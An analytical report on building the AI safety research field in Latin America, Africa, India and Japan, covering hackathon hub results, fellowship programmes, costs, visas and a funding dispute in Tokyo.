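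### Results by city

| Region | Hub city | Projects | In the top fifth of all 216 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin America | Bogotá | 11 | 6 |
| | Mérida | 9 | 1 |
| | Buenos Aires | 7 | 3 |
| | São Paulo | 6 | 3 |
| | Guadalajara | 5 | 0 |
| | Santa Cruz (Bolivia) | 5 | 0 |
| | Florianópolis | 2 | 1 |
| Africa | Cape Town | 14 | 3 |
| | Johannesburg | 9 | 2 |
| | Harare | 4 | 1 |
| | Lusaka | 4 | 0 |
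| | Dodoma | 1 | 0 |
| Asia | New Delhi | 21 | 2 |
| | Bengaluru | 14 | 2 |
| | Ho Chi Minh City | 11 | 4 |
| | Hanoi | 5 | 1 |
| | Da Nang | 1 | 1 |

These figures come from Gelves, who had access to Apart's internal catalogue. The Bogotá row counts only teams that worked at the hub. The other rows count every team that gave the city as its location, so they may include people who worked from home.

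Of the 216 projects, 129 came from the 17 hub cities and 87 from places without a hub. The two groups did about equally well. About 23% of projects from hub cities reached the top fifth, compared with roughly 15% of the others, but only about 8% reached the top tenth, compared with 13%. Four of the six winning teams were outside the hub cities, including one that took part remotely from Cali, Colombia. A local venue was not necessary for good work, but it may still have mattered for beginners, since people who can write a research report alone in a weekend probably have more experience than those who want mentors in the room.

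### What the ranking can measure

If every hub had attracted twice as many entrants of the same quality, each hub's share of the top fifth of projects would have stayed the same. So the ranking is a poor guide to whether people in a city are willing to work on AI safety. It is more sensitive to project quality, which depends on whom the organisers admitted and what mentoring they could offer.

Only 2 of New Delhi's 21 projects reached the top fifth, but it produced more projects than any other hub. Da Nang's event page listed 16 people, but the hub produced only one project, which reached the top fifth.

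The scores were probably noisy as well. Schipper, who judged eight reports at the September sprint, was told to spend 20 to 30 minutes on each, including written feedback. Schipper read seven in one evening and found that the standard applied had slipped by three quarters of a level during that time. A team's place could therefore depend partly on when a judge read its report.

Each city had so few projects that chance could produce most of the differences in the table. If New Delhi's projects were average, they would still do this badly about 18% of the time. Chance is a less likely explanation for Bogotá's result, because eleven average projects would place six or more in the top fifth only about 1% of the time. With 17 hubs, though, the chance that at least one would do this well is considerably higher.

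### Bogotá: 179 applicants and 33 participants

The Bogotá hub had room for about 40 people, and 179 applied, or about four and a half per place. ML4Good, which asks for a much longer commitment, had seven applicants per place. Gelves accepted around 60 people, expecting some to drop out. Thirty-three came on the Friday, and 25 of them submitted a report. A national election on the Sunday kept some people away, including one strong applicant who had to serve at the polls.

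How Gelves found applicants bears on whether participation was limited by a shortage of places or a shortage of contacts. ML4Good's organisers had struggled to reach people outside existing AI safety circles. In Bogotá, AI agents searched for the WhatsApp groups of Colombia's technology communities, drafted messages to them, and helped send personal emails to about 50 professors. Nearly all the applicants came through direct approaches like these. LinkedIn advertisements cost about $180 and produced one application. Gelves thought recruiting well-known judges and speakers had done the most to attract strong applicants.

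So a first-time organiser could find plenty of interested people without relying on the usual forums. This favours the supply-side explanation, at least for the first step of applying. It is weaker evidence about complete outsiders, because Gelves gave priority to applicants who had already engaged with AI safety. Applicants also described on the form what problem they would like to work on and how they would start, which let the organisers weigh preparation as well as credentials. This selection must explain some of Bogotá's success in the ranking.

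Most participants were still new to research in the field. Of the 13 who answered a survey beforehand, two had published AI safety work, and nine had at most taken a course or read about the subject. Afterwards, 14 of 16 respondents said they were trying to move into AI safety, but Gelves advises treating that figure cautiously, and about half the participants did not answer. Nine of the 16 said they were continuing their project or starting related work, a more concrete commitment, though nobody had yet checked whether they followed through.

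The winning projects also show that Apart defined AI safety broadly. One Bogotá team won $1,000 for a dataset and policy analysis of attacks by Colombian armed groups using modified commercial drones. Another studied which steps in a model's reasoning lead it to socially biased answers. The hackathon is therefore better evidence of interest in AI's harms generally than of interest in catastrophic risks from advanced AI.

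### Was organisers' time the real shortage?

Gelves concludes that a lack of organisers' time held the hub back, not a lack of talent or money. The weekend of AI safety research cost about $3,430 for 33 participants, or $104 each, so it did not need a large grant. Apart paid roughly $3,030 of this and AI Safety Colombia paid the rest. Nearly half the money went on food, and only $528 went on the house.

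But the total leaves out the organiser's unpaid labour. Gelves worked on the event on nights and weekends around a full-time job, and now asks for funding to do it full-time. If the preparation took half of each working week for six weeks, paying for it at the $3,000 a month that BAISH in Buenos Aires wanted to pay its organisers would add about $2,100. That would bring the cost to around $170 per participant, which is still cheap.

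A request for a salary is hard to reconcile with the claim that money was not the constraint. Gelves has shown only that it was easy to find money for venues and meals but not for somebody's job. BAISH also had funders who would pay for running costs but not salaries. Both cases fit the supply-side explanation if "supply" includes organisers' pay as well as places. Gelves stands to gain from this diagnosis, although that doesn't make it wrong.

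Pay may not be enough, either. Gelves has yet to find an experienced co-director, and says that running the hub largely alone made it fragile. After a week of too little sleep, Gelves handed the opening remarks to a volunteer without checking them, and the session fell flat. A salary would have given Gelves more time to prepare, but would not by itself have provided a second person able to take over.

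The claim about talent also needs qualifying, because Bogotá had plenty of capable beginners but was short of senior talent. The strongest technical mentors were available only online, and technical teams said they needed more help in person. Gelves explains that Colombia has few leading technical researchers in AI safety, and that most of them live abroad. One of them, Juan Felipe Cerón, works at OpenAI in San Francisco and gave the closing talk remotely. Paying a local organiser would not quickly fix this shortage.

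### Two hubs in Mexico

AI Safety México, a volunteer group, ran hubs in Mérida and Guadalajara on the same weekend. *Running two AI Safety hackathon hubs in Mexico* (Montalvo, Valdivia and colleagues, 2026), written by the group's organisers, describes both hubs.

| | Bogotá | Mérida and Guadalajara |
|---|---|---|
| Applied or registered | 179 | 106 |
| Took part | 33 | 65 (44 in Mérida, 18 in Guadalajara, 3 online) |
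| Projects | 11 | 19 |
| Projects in the top fifth | 6 | 1 |
| Cost per participant | About $104 | About $35 |
| Organisers | Mainly one, for six weeks | Six, for about three months |
| Language | Bilingual website | Mainly Spanish, with English support |

The Mexican total of 19 projects is higher than the 14 listed in the catalogue for the two cities, probably because some teams gave a different location. The cost was low mostly because the organisers got free venues from universities and a state innovation centre. The organisers were unpaid here too.

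Mexico attracted twice as many participants as Bogotá, but their projects ranked much lower. Only 4 of Mexico's 19 projects reached the top half, compared with the 9 or 10 expected by chance. The organisers considered this notable because almost none of the participants had experience of AI safety research, and the comparison with Bogotá partly supports their view. None of the Mexican participants had published in the field, and only a handful had encountered it informally. Most were students or early in their careers, largely from two partner universities.

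The organisers also held talks in the months before the event and a three-hour practice session on the first day, where they learned that many participants expected to build a product rather than do research. Mentors then had time to redirect them. The Mexican hubs ranked lower than Bogotá despite having six organisers and twice the preparation time, so a lack of organising capacity probably does not explain the difference. Bogotá's stricter selection is a likelier reason.

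Mexico may be the more encouraging case for participation. Bogotá's organisers selected people who were already interested and gave them a place to work, while the Mexican organisers introduced 65 people to a subject that most of them barely knew, for about $2,300 in total. Existing networks mattered less for the Mexican attendees than for the organisers, who relied on their contacts for speakers and mentors, many of whom they had met through the BlueDot Impact community.

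### English-speaking hubs and the others

The Mexican organisers believed that running the event mainly in Spanish removed a barrier. Their event is a better test of this than the English-language programmes of ML4Good and BAISH, but Montalvo and colleagues did not report how many participants would have skipped an event in English. Free venues, university partners and months of talks could also explain the turnout. Adding a question about language to the registration form would have been an easy way to find out.

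Cape Town, Johannesburg, Harare and Lusaka, all in countries where universities teach in English, produced 31 projects, of which six (19%) reached the top fifth. The ten hubs in Latin America and Vietnam produced 62 projects, of which 20 (32%) reached the top fifth. Excluding Bogotá lowers the second figure to 27%. If weak English were a severe handicap for participants, one would expect the opposite pattern.

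This is only weak evidence against the language explanation, because language may have its main effect before anybody submits a project. Students who read English badly might never have heard of the hackathon, and those in the ranking could be the ones with the best English in their city. Participants could also have used AI models to translate or polish their reports. The number of projects is a slightly better measure of who came, and the African hubs were a little ahead, with about eight projects each against six in Latin America and Vietnam. But that number also depends on the size of the room and the energy of the host.

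Four English-speaking hubs are too few to separate the effect of language from other differences between cities. AI Safety South Africa ran two of them, which produced 23 of the four hubs' 31 projects, so their figures largely reflect one organisation's work. The hubs also competed under regional judges, and many of their participants presumably spoke another language at home. The two Indian cities, where students can also usually work in English, placed only 4 of 35 projects in the top fifth, but this doesn't show that English is a disadvantage.

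### After the weekend

A weekend hackathon can show whether people apply, attend and finish a first project, but not whether they will publish research or find paid work. The reports participants write in those 48 hours are not yet publications.

Apart selected a Mexican project on national sovereignty and AI regulation for its fellowship, which is the clearest follow-up to the event. In July, Apart had not yet decided which Bogotá participants to take into its research programme. Gelves was meanwhile holding one-to-one meetings, sharing entry-level opportunities in a WhatsApp group and discussing a local research group on AI control, the study of how to safely use AI systems that might be untrustworthy. Nobody seems to have published figures on what the June participants were doing by late 2026.

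Apart's record suggests that only a small minority of participants will go much further through its own programmes. Apart Research's *About* reports more than 8,700 sprint participants, 1,700 projects, 100 fellows and 60 publications since it began, or roughly one fellow for every 87 participants. At the same ratio of fellows to projects, the 216 June projects would produce about 13 fellows across three continents. Others could enter the field through a BlueDot course or an ML4Good camp, for example.

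Bogotá's rejected applicants could help show whether attending made a difference. Gelves turned away about 120 people, some of whom must have been nearly as strong as those admitted. Comparing these applicants with the lowest-scoring people admitted would be imprecise with only 33 participants, but several hubs that kept their application scores could pool their data.

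## India: fellowships where universities teach in English

The hackathon hubs in New Delhi and Bengaluru produced 35 projects, more than the hubs of any other country. Indian universities teach largely in English, so if language were the main obstacle to participation, India should have had many AI safety researchers years ago.

Neither head-count of the field lists an organisation in India. Both count Indians who work in Berkeley under American organisations, but a language barrier is unlikely to explain a gap this large. Students from smaller colleges may struggle in an English interview, but the Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs) alone produce many times more graduates each year than all the field's fellowships could take. For those graduates, the likelier explanations are supply, networks and culture.

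### Programmes since 2023

Students at IIT Delhi organised one of the first courses, AISCF IIT Delhi's *IIT Delhi AI Safety Careers Fellowship*. It was an eight-week reading group on campus, starting in August 2023, that used BlueDot Impact's curriculum and advice. The organisers expected 24 to 30 students and planned to divide them into three groups by machine learning experience.

More money came through Impact Academy, a non-profit. Its three founders had earlier run Future Academy, a six-month programme for 21 students and young professionals from around the world. Open Philanthropy gave $62,000 towards Future Academy, to introduce promising people to effective altruism. According to Impact Academy's *Brief Theory of Change and Plans*, the founders set up Impact Academy in February 2023 and raised more than $3 million for it and its next projects, including a planned Indian edition of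 Future Academy.

In 2024 Impact Academy helped launch Axiom Futures, an Indian initiative for technical research and field-building. Axiom's two-month pilot fellowship began that June. Fellows worked full-time on an alignment project with a mentor from an established laboratory or institution. They received a stipend, housing and office space in Bangalore, and a week in London.

Axiom Futures also scheduled an online introductory course of eight to ten weeks for the same summer. *Announcing open applications for the AI Safety Careers Course India 2024!* invited students and young professionals, including lawyers and economists, to apply. The course was mainly for Indians, including those living abroad, but was open to people of any nationality, so even a full enrolment list would overstate the number of participants in India.

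By the end of 2024, Impact Academy was recruiting worldwide for the Global AI Safety Fellowship, which would place people with research organisations for three to six months. AI Safety India, a separate volunteer group, announced its first course in 2025.

| Date | Programme | Location | Applicants | Places | Known funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | IIT Delhi course | Campus | | 24 to 30 expected | |
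| June 2024 | Axiom pilot fellowship | Bangalore, with a week in London | | | |
| June to August 2024 | AI Safety Careers Course | Online | | | |
| 2025 | Global AI Safety Fellowship | Partner organisations, mostly abroad | | | |
| June 2025 | Alignment retreat | Ooty, in southern India | 25 | 15 | About $35 from each participant |
| June to August 2025 | AI Safety India course | Online | | Over 100 hoped for | None from its Manifund appeal |

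Cells are blank where no figure seems to be public. The missing figures include the number of fellows in each of Impact Academy's two research fellowships, which were probably the most expensive programmes in the table. The $3 million also covered work outside India, so it can't be used to calculate a cost per Indian participant.

### Who could raise money

In *Fundamentals of Safe AI*, a post on the crowdfunding site Manifund, AI Safety India's founder (username adityaraj) asked for at least $6,710 and raised nothing. That minimum was less than a four-hundredth of what Impact Academy had obtained. With $34,210, AI Safety India could also have paid its organisers and discussion leaders.

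AI Safety India planned *Fundamentals of Safe AI* as a free ten-week course ending with a two-week project. The organisers meant to notify applicants by the day applications closed, so they can't have intended to be very selective. Introductory places were probably easy to get, as they were in Germany. The group planned to follow the course with an in-person research fellowship in India, modelled partly on MATS. Volunteers would have found that much harder to provide without money.

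The contrast partly fits the network explanation, since Impact Academy's founders had already run a programme with Open Philanthropy's support. But AI Safety India had contacts too. Its founder, Raj, is a fellow of the remote research programme SPAR, and its advisers included an organiser from ML4Good and AI Safety Collab. Those contacts could help with teaching but evidently didn't bring in a funder.

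The request itself also had weaknesses. Its minimum budget included $6,000 for software, with $1,500 each for two competing video-call services. A donor could reasonably have concluded that a volunteer course didn't need the money, so the failed appeal is poor evidence that funders neglect India.

Some money reached Indian organisers and teachers. Open Philanthropy's *International Institute of Information Technology Hyderabad AI Systems Course* records $7,000 for a university course on responsible and safe AI, taught by Ponnurangam Kumaraguru. Aditya Arpitha Prasad coordinates alignment field-building in India through a Centre for Effective Altruism grant programme. If that grant pays a salary, India has had support that the groups in Buenos Aires and Bogotá were still asking for.

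The best record of local demand comes from a very cheap week-long alignment retreat that two organisers held in the hill town of Ooty in June 2025. *Reflections from Ooty retreat 2.0*, their account, reports 25 applications for 15 places. That is fewer than two per place, compared with about seven at an ML4Good camp. The low ratio may reflect poor publicity more than low interest, since some participants complained of short notice. Participants also contributed to the cost, whereas an ML4Good camp would have been free.

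### Work in India and placements abroad

The Indian programmes aimed at different results. The campus course, the retreat and AI Safety India's planned fellowship would increase the number of people studying or researching AI safety in India. The Global AI Safety Fellowship was more likely to increase the number of Indians in the field, wherever they live. Its partners included the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, FAR.AI, Conjecture and the British government's AI Safety Institute. andpurpose.world's *Call for Grant Applications* also lists Mila, a research institute in Montreal.

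Axiom's pilot combined the two. Its fellows lived in Bangalore but had mentors from established laboratories and met people in London, so they could make contacts without moving. One of Axiom's research managers was an IIT Bombay graduate who also worked as an engineer at FAR.AI. Like the AISAR organiser in Buenos Aires who had been through MATS, this manager could connect local students with a foreign laboratory.

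A placement abroad takes people further into AI safety work than an introductory course does. Fellows get daily supervision and a chance to show an employer their abilities. Impact Academy told applicants that those who performed well would have reliable opportunities to stay on full-time. A reading group in Delhi reaches more people for the same money, but most of them will still need a supervisor after it.

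Finding people for the placements was not easy. Impact Academy offered $2,000 to anyone who referred a candidate it later selected, and an organisation with too many excellent applicants would have little reason to pay for more. ML4Good had a similar problem. Both organisations may have been limited by their ability to find good candidates rather than by the number of places they could offer.

*What 300 conversations taught us about community building in India*, an essay by organisers of two effective altruism conferences there, describes a "perceived surplus of technical talent" but few organisations to employ it. The organisers think Indians miss real opportunities because they lack research training. They found more demand for mentors, career guidance and long-term roles than for one-off events. They were writing about effective altruism in general, so their observations apply to AI safety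 only if newcomers to the two fields are similar.

The essay also describes pressure to earn. Many of the people the organisers met, mostly aged 18 to 35, expected to support retired parents or younger siblings. They would watch friends advance in ordinary jobs while their own work brought no visible progress for months. The organisers advise anyone choosing an unconventional career to have enough money for two years. A decent salary would remove most of the barrier these family duties create, so the supply-side explanation fits better than a cultural one.

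India has some relevant jobs. *Young Ambassador, Technology and Society Program, Carnegie India* offered recent graduates a year of full-time policy research in New Delhi on AI and other technologies. ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* includes Anna Upreti, a research engineer at Sarvam AI, an AI company in Bangalore. Upreti was one of 15 people who built a large language model there from scratch, and worked on making it safer and better at conversation in 22 Indian languages. Upreti's fellowship project at ERA, in Cambridge, was about how a model's beliefs about oversight affect its behaviour. People can therefore get relevant experience at an Indian AI company before they join any safety programme.

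### Visas at the main fellowships

Needing a visa is an obstacle for Indian applicants to British and American fellowships, though some programmes help. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2025*, at an AI governance institute in London, offered £11,000 for three months, travel support and visa sponsorship. Fellows who needed a visa had to stay in the country where they applied while officials considered the application. The fellowship ran on fixed dates from 9 June to 31 August, so a fellow delayed by three weeks would have missed about a quarter of the time in London.

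Impact Academy made its placements "subject to visa" and offered fellows with delayed visas a desk at a shared office in another AI safety hub. Fellows could continue their research there, but they would miss some of the everyday contact that makes a placement valuable. The offer would help an Indian fellow only if the office was in India or in a country that was easier to enter. The Cape Town fellowship was also partly a response to visa problems.

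Permission to attend a fellowship also doesn't usually include permission to take a permanent job. An employer who wants to hire an Indian fellow may have to sponsor a work visa, which a British or American fellow wouldn't need. A small non-profit that has never sponsored anyone might hire the second-best candidate instead. This could reduce the number of Indians in paid posts even if fellowships admitted them at the same rate as everyone else.

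Still, competition excludes far more applicants than visas do. Pivotal, a research fellowship in London, accepts about 3% of applicants and says similar programmes accept 1% to 5%. At a 3% acceptance rate, about 97 of every 100 Indian applicants would be rejected whatever their passports. Visa problems could exclude at most the other three, although they may also discourage people from applying. Easier visas would mainly help applicants who already win places, while a new fellowship in Bangalore would also help those who are rejected.

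### The Global South network and a different agenda

On 20 February 2026, at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, research and civil society organisations launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI. Its founders include Digital Futures Lab, an Indian research organisation, the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras, and ITS Rio in Brazil. Urvashi Aneja of Digital Futures Lab described the network's purpose as "field building within the Global South around AI safety". Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) lists five projects for its first year:

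- tests of how well models work in many languages
- a classification of harms related to gender
- guidance for governments that buy AI systems
- better methods of evaluation, applied to effects on jobs
- evaluations of AI tools for health workers

The work is about AI systems that hospitals, schools and governments are already starting to use. None of it is about AI escaping human control or helping somebody make a biological weapon. At the launch, Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation said that a phrase meaning a woman's waters have broken can be translated literally as "thrown away water", so an AI system might miss a medical emergency.

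Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the IIT Madras centre and co-chaired the summit's working group on safe and trusted AI, has defended this choice of subjects. In an interview, *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026), he responded to the complaint that India had moved the summits away from safety. He said that more than 60% of the events had dealt with access, safety, cross-border cooperation and related matters. That category is very broad and could include events on access to AI that did not involve safety.

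Ravindran also argued that where AI could bring basic health care and education to people who lack them, it would be wrong to open the conversation with a "0.0001 percent existential risk". A one-in-a-million risk would be a strange place to start, but many AI safety researchers think the risk is thousands of times higher, and his argument would be much weaker at 1% or more. He also doubted that AI would be ready to act independently in his lifetime, so he and those researchers disagree partly on a factual question, how capable AI will become. His scepticism, like Alexander Ditzend's in Argentina, is weak evidence about national culture.

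Ravindran also saw dangers in the most advanced models. He called their new ability to find and exploit software flaws alarming for anyone who is complacent, and wanted India to patch its systems quickly. He thought researchers were neglecting emotional dependence on AI, and he counted job losses as a safety issue. Many people in Berkeley would rank these problems differently, but Ravindran is plainly interested in AI safety.

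Other events around the summit had similar priorities. In November 2025 about 100 people met in Delhi to discuss AI safety institutes for the Global South (LIRNEasia, 2025). On 18 February People+ai's *Safe AI* addressed who should decide when a system is safe enough for a whole population. The same day, AI Safety Connect, an international organisation, held an invitation-only event in Delhi. CIOL's *AI Safety Connect at India AI Impact Summit* describes its concern as governing advanced AI before systems cross critical thresholds. Catastrophic risk was on the agenda in Delhi that week partly because visitors raised it.

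The younger Indians in the training programmes had different interests. The IIT Delhi course began with artificial general intelligence, then covered how a trained system can end up with the wrong goals. At Ooty, participants debated existential risk and preferred a scenario called gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as AI takes over economic and social roles. They compared this to the way small cultures are already losing their customs to the internet, English and fast food. Gradual disempowerment is a catastrophic risk but, much like the problems that concern the network, it comes from widespread deployment.

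These students had chosen a course or retreat on alignment, so they were unlikely to represent Indian opinion. The network's founders are not representative either, since they depend on institutions that want help with the AI systems in use now. Both groups are still evidence against the idea that Indians find AI safety unattractive. More plausibly, established Indian institutions favour work on present harms, while some students are interested in the same questions as students in London. Counting only people who work on catastrophic risk would leave out most of the network.

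The institutions' agenda is also short of money. The summit's planned Trusted AI Commons, a shared library of tests and safety tools, did not get enough funding to develop new ones, according to Singh and Ravindran. The network had the Indian government's approval but no government backing. After the summit, *Field Notes from India #1* complained about the number of proposals for further meetings, almost none of which explained who would do the work afterwards. Its author called the Indian community "a village" and suspected that the meetings would bring the same people together again. The community was not tiny, though, as 107 people registered for BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety and Governance Virtual Event*, held online two weeks before the summit.

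### The missing numbers

The most useful missing figures are how many people in India applied to Axiom's pilot in Bangalore, how many got places, and where those fellows work now. Hundreds of local applicants for a dozen places would be good evidence against the cultural explanation. If most of the fellows did well but then returned to ordinary software jobs, the shortage would be in paid posts. If they found posts only in London or Berkeley, India would have gained few researchers.

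For placements abroad, the fellowships would need to publish how many Indians applied, how many they accepted and how many started. Few applications would suggest a lack of contacts or interest. Many applications with an unusually low acceptance rate would suggest weak research training, or selectors who don't know how to judge Indian degrees. If Indians won places at the usual rate but often failed to start, visa problems would be the most likely cause.

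Organisers may struggle to collect later outcomes by survey. *What 300 conversations taught us about community building in India* reports that even five to ten reminders brought in few responses. For a small fellowship, looking up every former fellow's current job would take an afternoon and would miss fewer of those who left the field than a survey would.

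## Japan: a dispute over whether money is the constraint

Japan has had regular AI safety meetings since 2023 but very few paid posts. In August 2026 Esa Koskinen, volunteer director of the study group AI Safety Tokyo, argued in *Case for funding AI safety in Japan* that about $2.1 million would largely fix this. An engineer who teaches AI safety in Tokyo replied that money would change nothing until Japan had a clear strategy for the field. Both work in the same small community and have an interest in the answer.

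### From a study group to a conference in Oxford

People in Japan had met occasionally to discuss AI safety since 2018. The meetings became regular in January 2023, when Blaine Rogers, a machine learning engineer, started AI Safety Tokyo. Rogers knew of nobody else in the country who was inclined to work on the subject. In its first year the group held 47 weekly seminars, with about seven people at each. Fifty-two people came at least once, and 31 of them came back. They included employees of Google, Amazon and Rakuten. The group counted four mid-career people as highly engaged, though two were still only looking into a career change.

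Rogers paid for all of this, at first because a visa problem ruled out applying for grants. Rogers later offered donors an "impact certificate", a way to pay for work that has already succeeded, but nobody bid.

The Japan AI Alignment Conference followed in March 2023, with 27 participants from Japan, 21 from the West and 17 online. Two companies, Araya and Conjecture, organised it, and the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a grant-maker linked to effective altruism, covered the costs. Araya then hired at least one person to work on alignment full-time, and an online group started by participants grew to nearly 150 members. The organisers still doubted that they had achieved much. They thought the early signs would have looked about the same whether or not the conference had started a lasting conversation. If it had not, they thought Conjecture probably shouldn't run more of them.

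The best evidence for a lasting effect is the AI Alignment Network (ALIGN), which Japanese researchers founded after the conference. But ChatGPT was only a few months old at the time, and Rogers admitted that excitement about language models had helped everyone.

| Date | Conference | Place | Attendance |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Japan AI Alignment Conference | Tokyo | 65, including 17 online |
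| April 2024 | Technical AI Safety (TAIS) | Tokyo | 105 |
| April 2025 | TAIS | Tokyo | 169 |
| May 2026 | TAIS | Oxford | Room for 300 |

AI Safety Tokyo ran the 2024 and 2025 conferences with Noeon Research, a company whose staff included Rogers. *We ran an AI safety conference in Tokyo. It went really well* describes two days of talks in 2024 by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. The 2025 event lasted one afternoon, and its registration page, *Technical AI Safety (TAIS) Conference 2025* (2025), shows 169 attendees.

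The conference had brought foreign researchers to Tokyo, but in 2026 Noeon held it in Oxford with a university institute, and MATS sponsored it. Koskinen blames the move on a lack of money, because Tokyo had no funded organisations that could have kept the event. That may be right, but the organisers had moved as well. Rogers had returned to Britain in late 2024, and *Technical AI Safety (TAIS) Conference 2026* (2026) lists Rogers as the moderator of a panel. None of the eight advertised speakers worked at a Japanese institution.

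AI Safety Tokyo's seminar did not grow much. By 2025 it met monthly instead of weekly, still with about seven people at a time, and the organisation counted 13 regular members. But new groups had formed around it, so the seminar is a poor measure of participation across Japan.

### The case for $2.1 million

Koskinen spent about 120 hours reviewing the finances and grant applications of Japanese groups and independent researchers, and warned readers that the resulting estimates came from "an interested party". AI Safety Tokyo would be among the groups to benefit.

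| Group | People | Paid work |
|---|---|---|
| Shiba AI Lab | About 35 researchers | Almost none |
| Independent researchers | About 25 | Almost none |
| AI Safety Tokyo | 6 board members | Almost none |
| ALIGN | 6 board members | Almost none |
| AGI Hub, which informs the public about AI risks | 4 board members | One employee at $1,250 a month |
| TARA Tokyo, a technical course | 3 teaching assistants | About half a post |
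| Student chapters and other groups | About 25 volunteers | Almost none |

The rows add up to 104 people, though some probably appear twice, since the person who wrote the reply both does research with Shiba AI Lab and teaches a technical course. Koskinen puts the paid work at only 2.5 full-time equivalents, but volunteers ran about 80 events in a year, and Shiba's researchers have presented at ICML and ICLR, two of the main machine learning conferences. This much unpaid work seems hard to reconcile with a strong version of the cultural explanation, which implies that local interest is close to zero.

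Koskinen expects the groups could employ 44 people in 2027 with another $2.1 million, about 35 of them researchers. Koskinen puts the full cost of a mid-career researcher in Japan at $60,000 a year, including $40,000 in salary. At that rate, the 41.5 new posts would cost about $2.5 million, so the plan presumably includes some cheaper or part-year posts. Koskinen also estimates that an entry-level safety researcher in the United States costs at least 1.8 to 2.3 times as much as a mid-career researcher in Japan.

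The salary figure may be too low for the people these grants would need to attract. It is an average for Japanese researchers, and engineers at Google or Amazon in Tokyo probably earn much more. AI Safety Tokyo mostly reaches mid-career professionals, who care about job security. Past research grants in Japan have usually lasted 6 to 12 months, and some researchers have decided that an ordinary company job is better. Someone with a mortgage in Britain might decide the same, so this need not reflect a specifically Japanese preference for stable employment. Longer grants would address the concern in both countries.

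Koskinen's strongest evidence is that people in the community submitted 20 to 25 grant applications in 2026 and won only tiny sums for venues. If funders normally accept one such application in ten, 22 refusals in a row would happen by chance about 10% of the time. If they normally accept one in five, the chance falls to less than 1%. However, the same few people may have written many of the applications, so one weak research plan could account for several refusals.

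Most of the reasons people gave Koskinen for not getting grants concerned the difficulty of accessing funding. The most common was time, since winning a Western grant can take 50 to 200 hours of work. Others thought their chances were too low to justify applying, or had heard of only two funders, Coefficient Giving and the LTFF. Some had vague plans, and a few could not legally or practically receive foreign grants because of visa, tax or banking rules.

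Koskinen wants to set up a Japanese non-profit that would apply to foreign funders and pass the money on. If 20 people each apply to five funders, they write 100 applications. If they each applied once to the non-profit, and it applied to the five funders, there would be 25. Its staff would also know the applicants personally, which a grant officer in San Francisco usually doesn't. The non-profit would address a lack of contacts as much as a lack of money, and it would be useful even if foreign funders never increased their budgets for Japan.

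Koskinen knows of about a dozen people who came to Japan from overseas, did independent AI safety research for around six months, failed to find funding and left the field, and guesses that the true number is two to four times as high. Some had been through MATS or the demanding technical course ARENA, so they evidently did not lack places on training programmes.

In 2025, AI Safety Tokyo's organisers wrote that they lacked people with time and energy more than they lacked money, though money could buy some of that time. Gelves took much the same view in Bogotá. Open Philanthropy had named AI Safety Tokyo as the kind of group it would like to fund, but never funded it.

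### The reply: strategy before money

*AI safety in Japan has deeper problems than capital* argues that the groups are short of money but that this is not their main problem. Its author works for a Tokyo start-up under contract to the Cabinet Office and the government's Japan AI Safety Institute, and teaches the ARENA material to more than 20 students in the city.

The argument is roughly that countries such as Japan have too little computing power to bargain with the United States or China and cannot match American salaries, so they should pick a research problem that others have neglected and that their own companies need solved, such as how to verify the behaviour of AI models already in use. On this view, ambitious people will move to a country, or stay in it, for an interesting problem and a visible career. Japan has not chosen such a problem, so a grant would pay for people to work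 without a specific goal, and they would leave when it ended.

The claim that money "won't change anything at all" goes much too far. The dozen people Koskinen describes already had research they wanted to do, and they left when their savings ran low. Two years' salary would have kept at least some of them. The argument still has some merit, because a one-year stipend leaves open where a researcher will work in the third year, and Condor Camp in Brazil closed despite receiving nearly a million dollars.

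Somebody also has to write the strategy, and the reply's author is drafting one and looking for people to discuss it with. Koskinen says that lobbying the government would take many patient one-to-one meetings, which nobody wants to do unpaid but several people would do for a salary. So it seems a modest grant could produce the strategy that, according to the reply, must come first.

A funder could test the disagreement fairly cheaply by offering two-year salaries to ten researchers who were about to leave. Koskinen would expect most to stay in the field and in Japan. If the reply is right, they should gradually leave for Singapore or London even while the salaries last.

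### Singapore and South Korea

The reply's evidence comes from other Asian countries, mainly Singapore. The Singapore AI Safety Hub (SASH), which began as a local group, now recruits specialists from abroad. It built a prototype for verifying AI models and showed it at the World AI Conference in China in 2026. Neo Research, a project that started inside the hub, published an independent audit of a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a Berkeley research organisation, opened its first foreign office, also in Singapore.

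The reply connects these successes to a government that chose its priorities early. Singapore published an international list of research priorities in April 2025 and revised it in July 2026. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists contributors from the state's media and technology agency, local universities and SASH's Neo Research, alongside people from Alibaba, Oxford and the Center for AI Safety. A small local group therefore worked with the government and leading foreign researchers on one document. AI Safety Tokyo has attended events with Japan's institute, which is a weaker connection.

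Singapore differs from Japan in too many other ways for the comparison to settle much. Its civil servants and universities work in English, so a researcher from Berkeley can take a job there without learning another language. It was also an easy choice for ML4Good's Asian bootcamp. Its strategy came with state support, including a foundation under the government agency that promotes tools for testing AI. Separating the effect of strategy from that of money would require a country with a good plan but no funds.

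The dates don't support a causal link either. FAR.AI opened its office within weeks of the revised priorities, and an organisation needs longer than that to plan a foreign office. The reply's author concedes that the link may not be causal with the words "causal or not".

The Philippines may be a closer example of a field with a plan but little money. At a House of Representatives working group on 13 July 2026, members of Safe AI Philippines proposed whistleblower protection and a national institute for technical audits. A legislative researcher who had completed one of the group's courses put the phrase "catastrophic risks of AI" into the congressional record for the first time. That is considerable political access for a field the size of a volunteer group. But English is an official language there too, and influencing a bill is different from increasing the number of researchers.

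South Korea is the better comparison for Japan because it is a rich country where people work in their own language. The reply quotes a member of South Korea's AI safety institute, who said at a conference that the institute tests every model in a national AI competition for performance and safety every six months. Japan's institute has no obvious equivalent to this clear task. FAR.AI also held a workshop from its international series in South Korea, *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), with a professor from the Korean university KAIST on the programme committee.

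Neither fact measures how many Koreans work on AI safety. Tokyo had hosted an international conference in each of three years, yet Japan was still far behind, according to the reply. The Korean evidence concerns the work of one government office, and the reply gives no figures for Korean volunteers, students or independent researchers to compare with Koskinen's.

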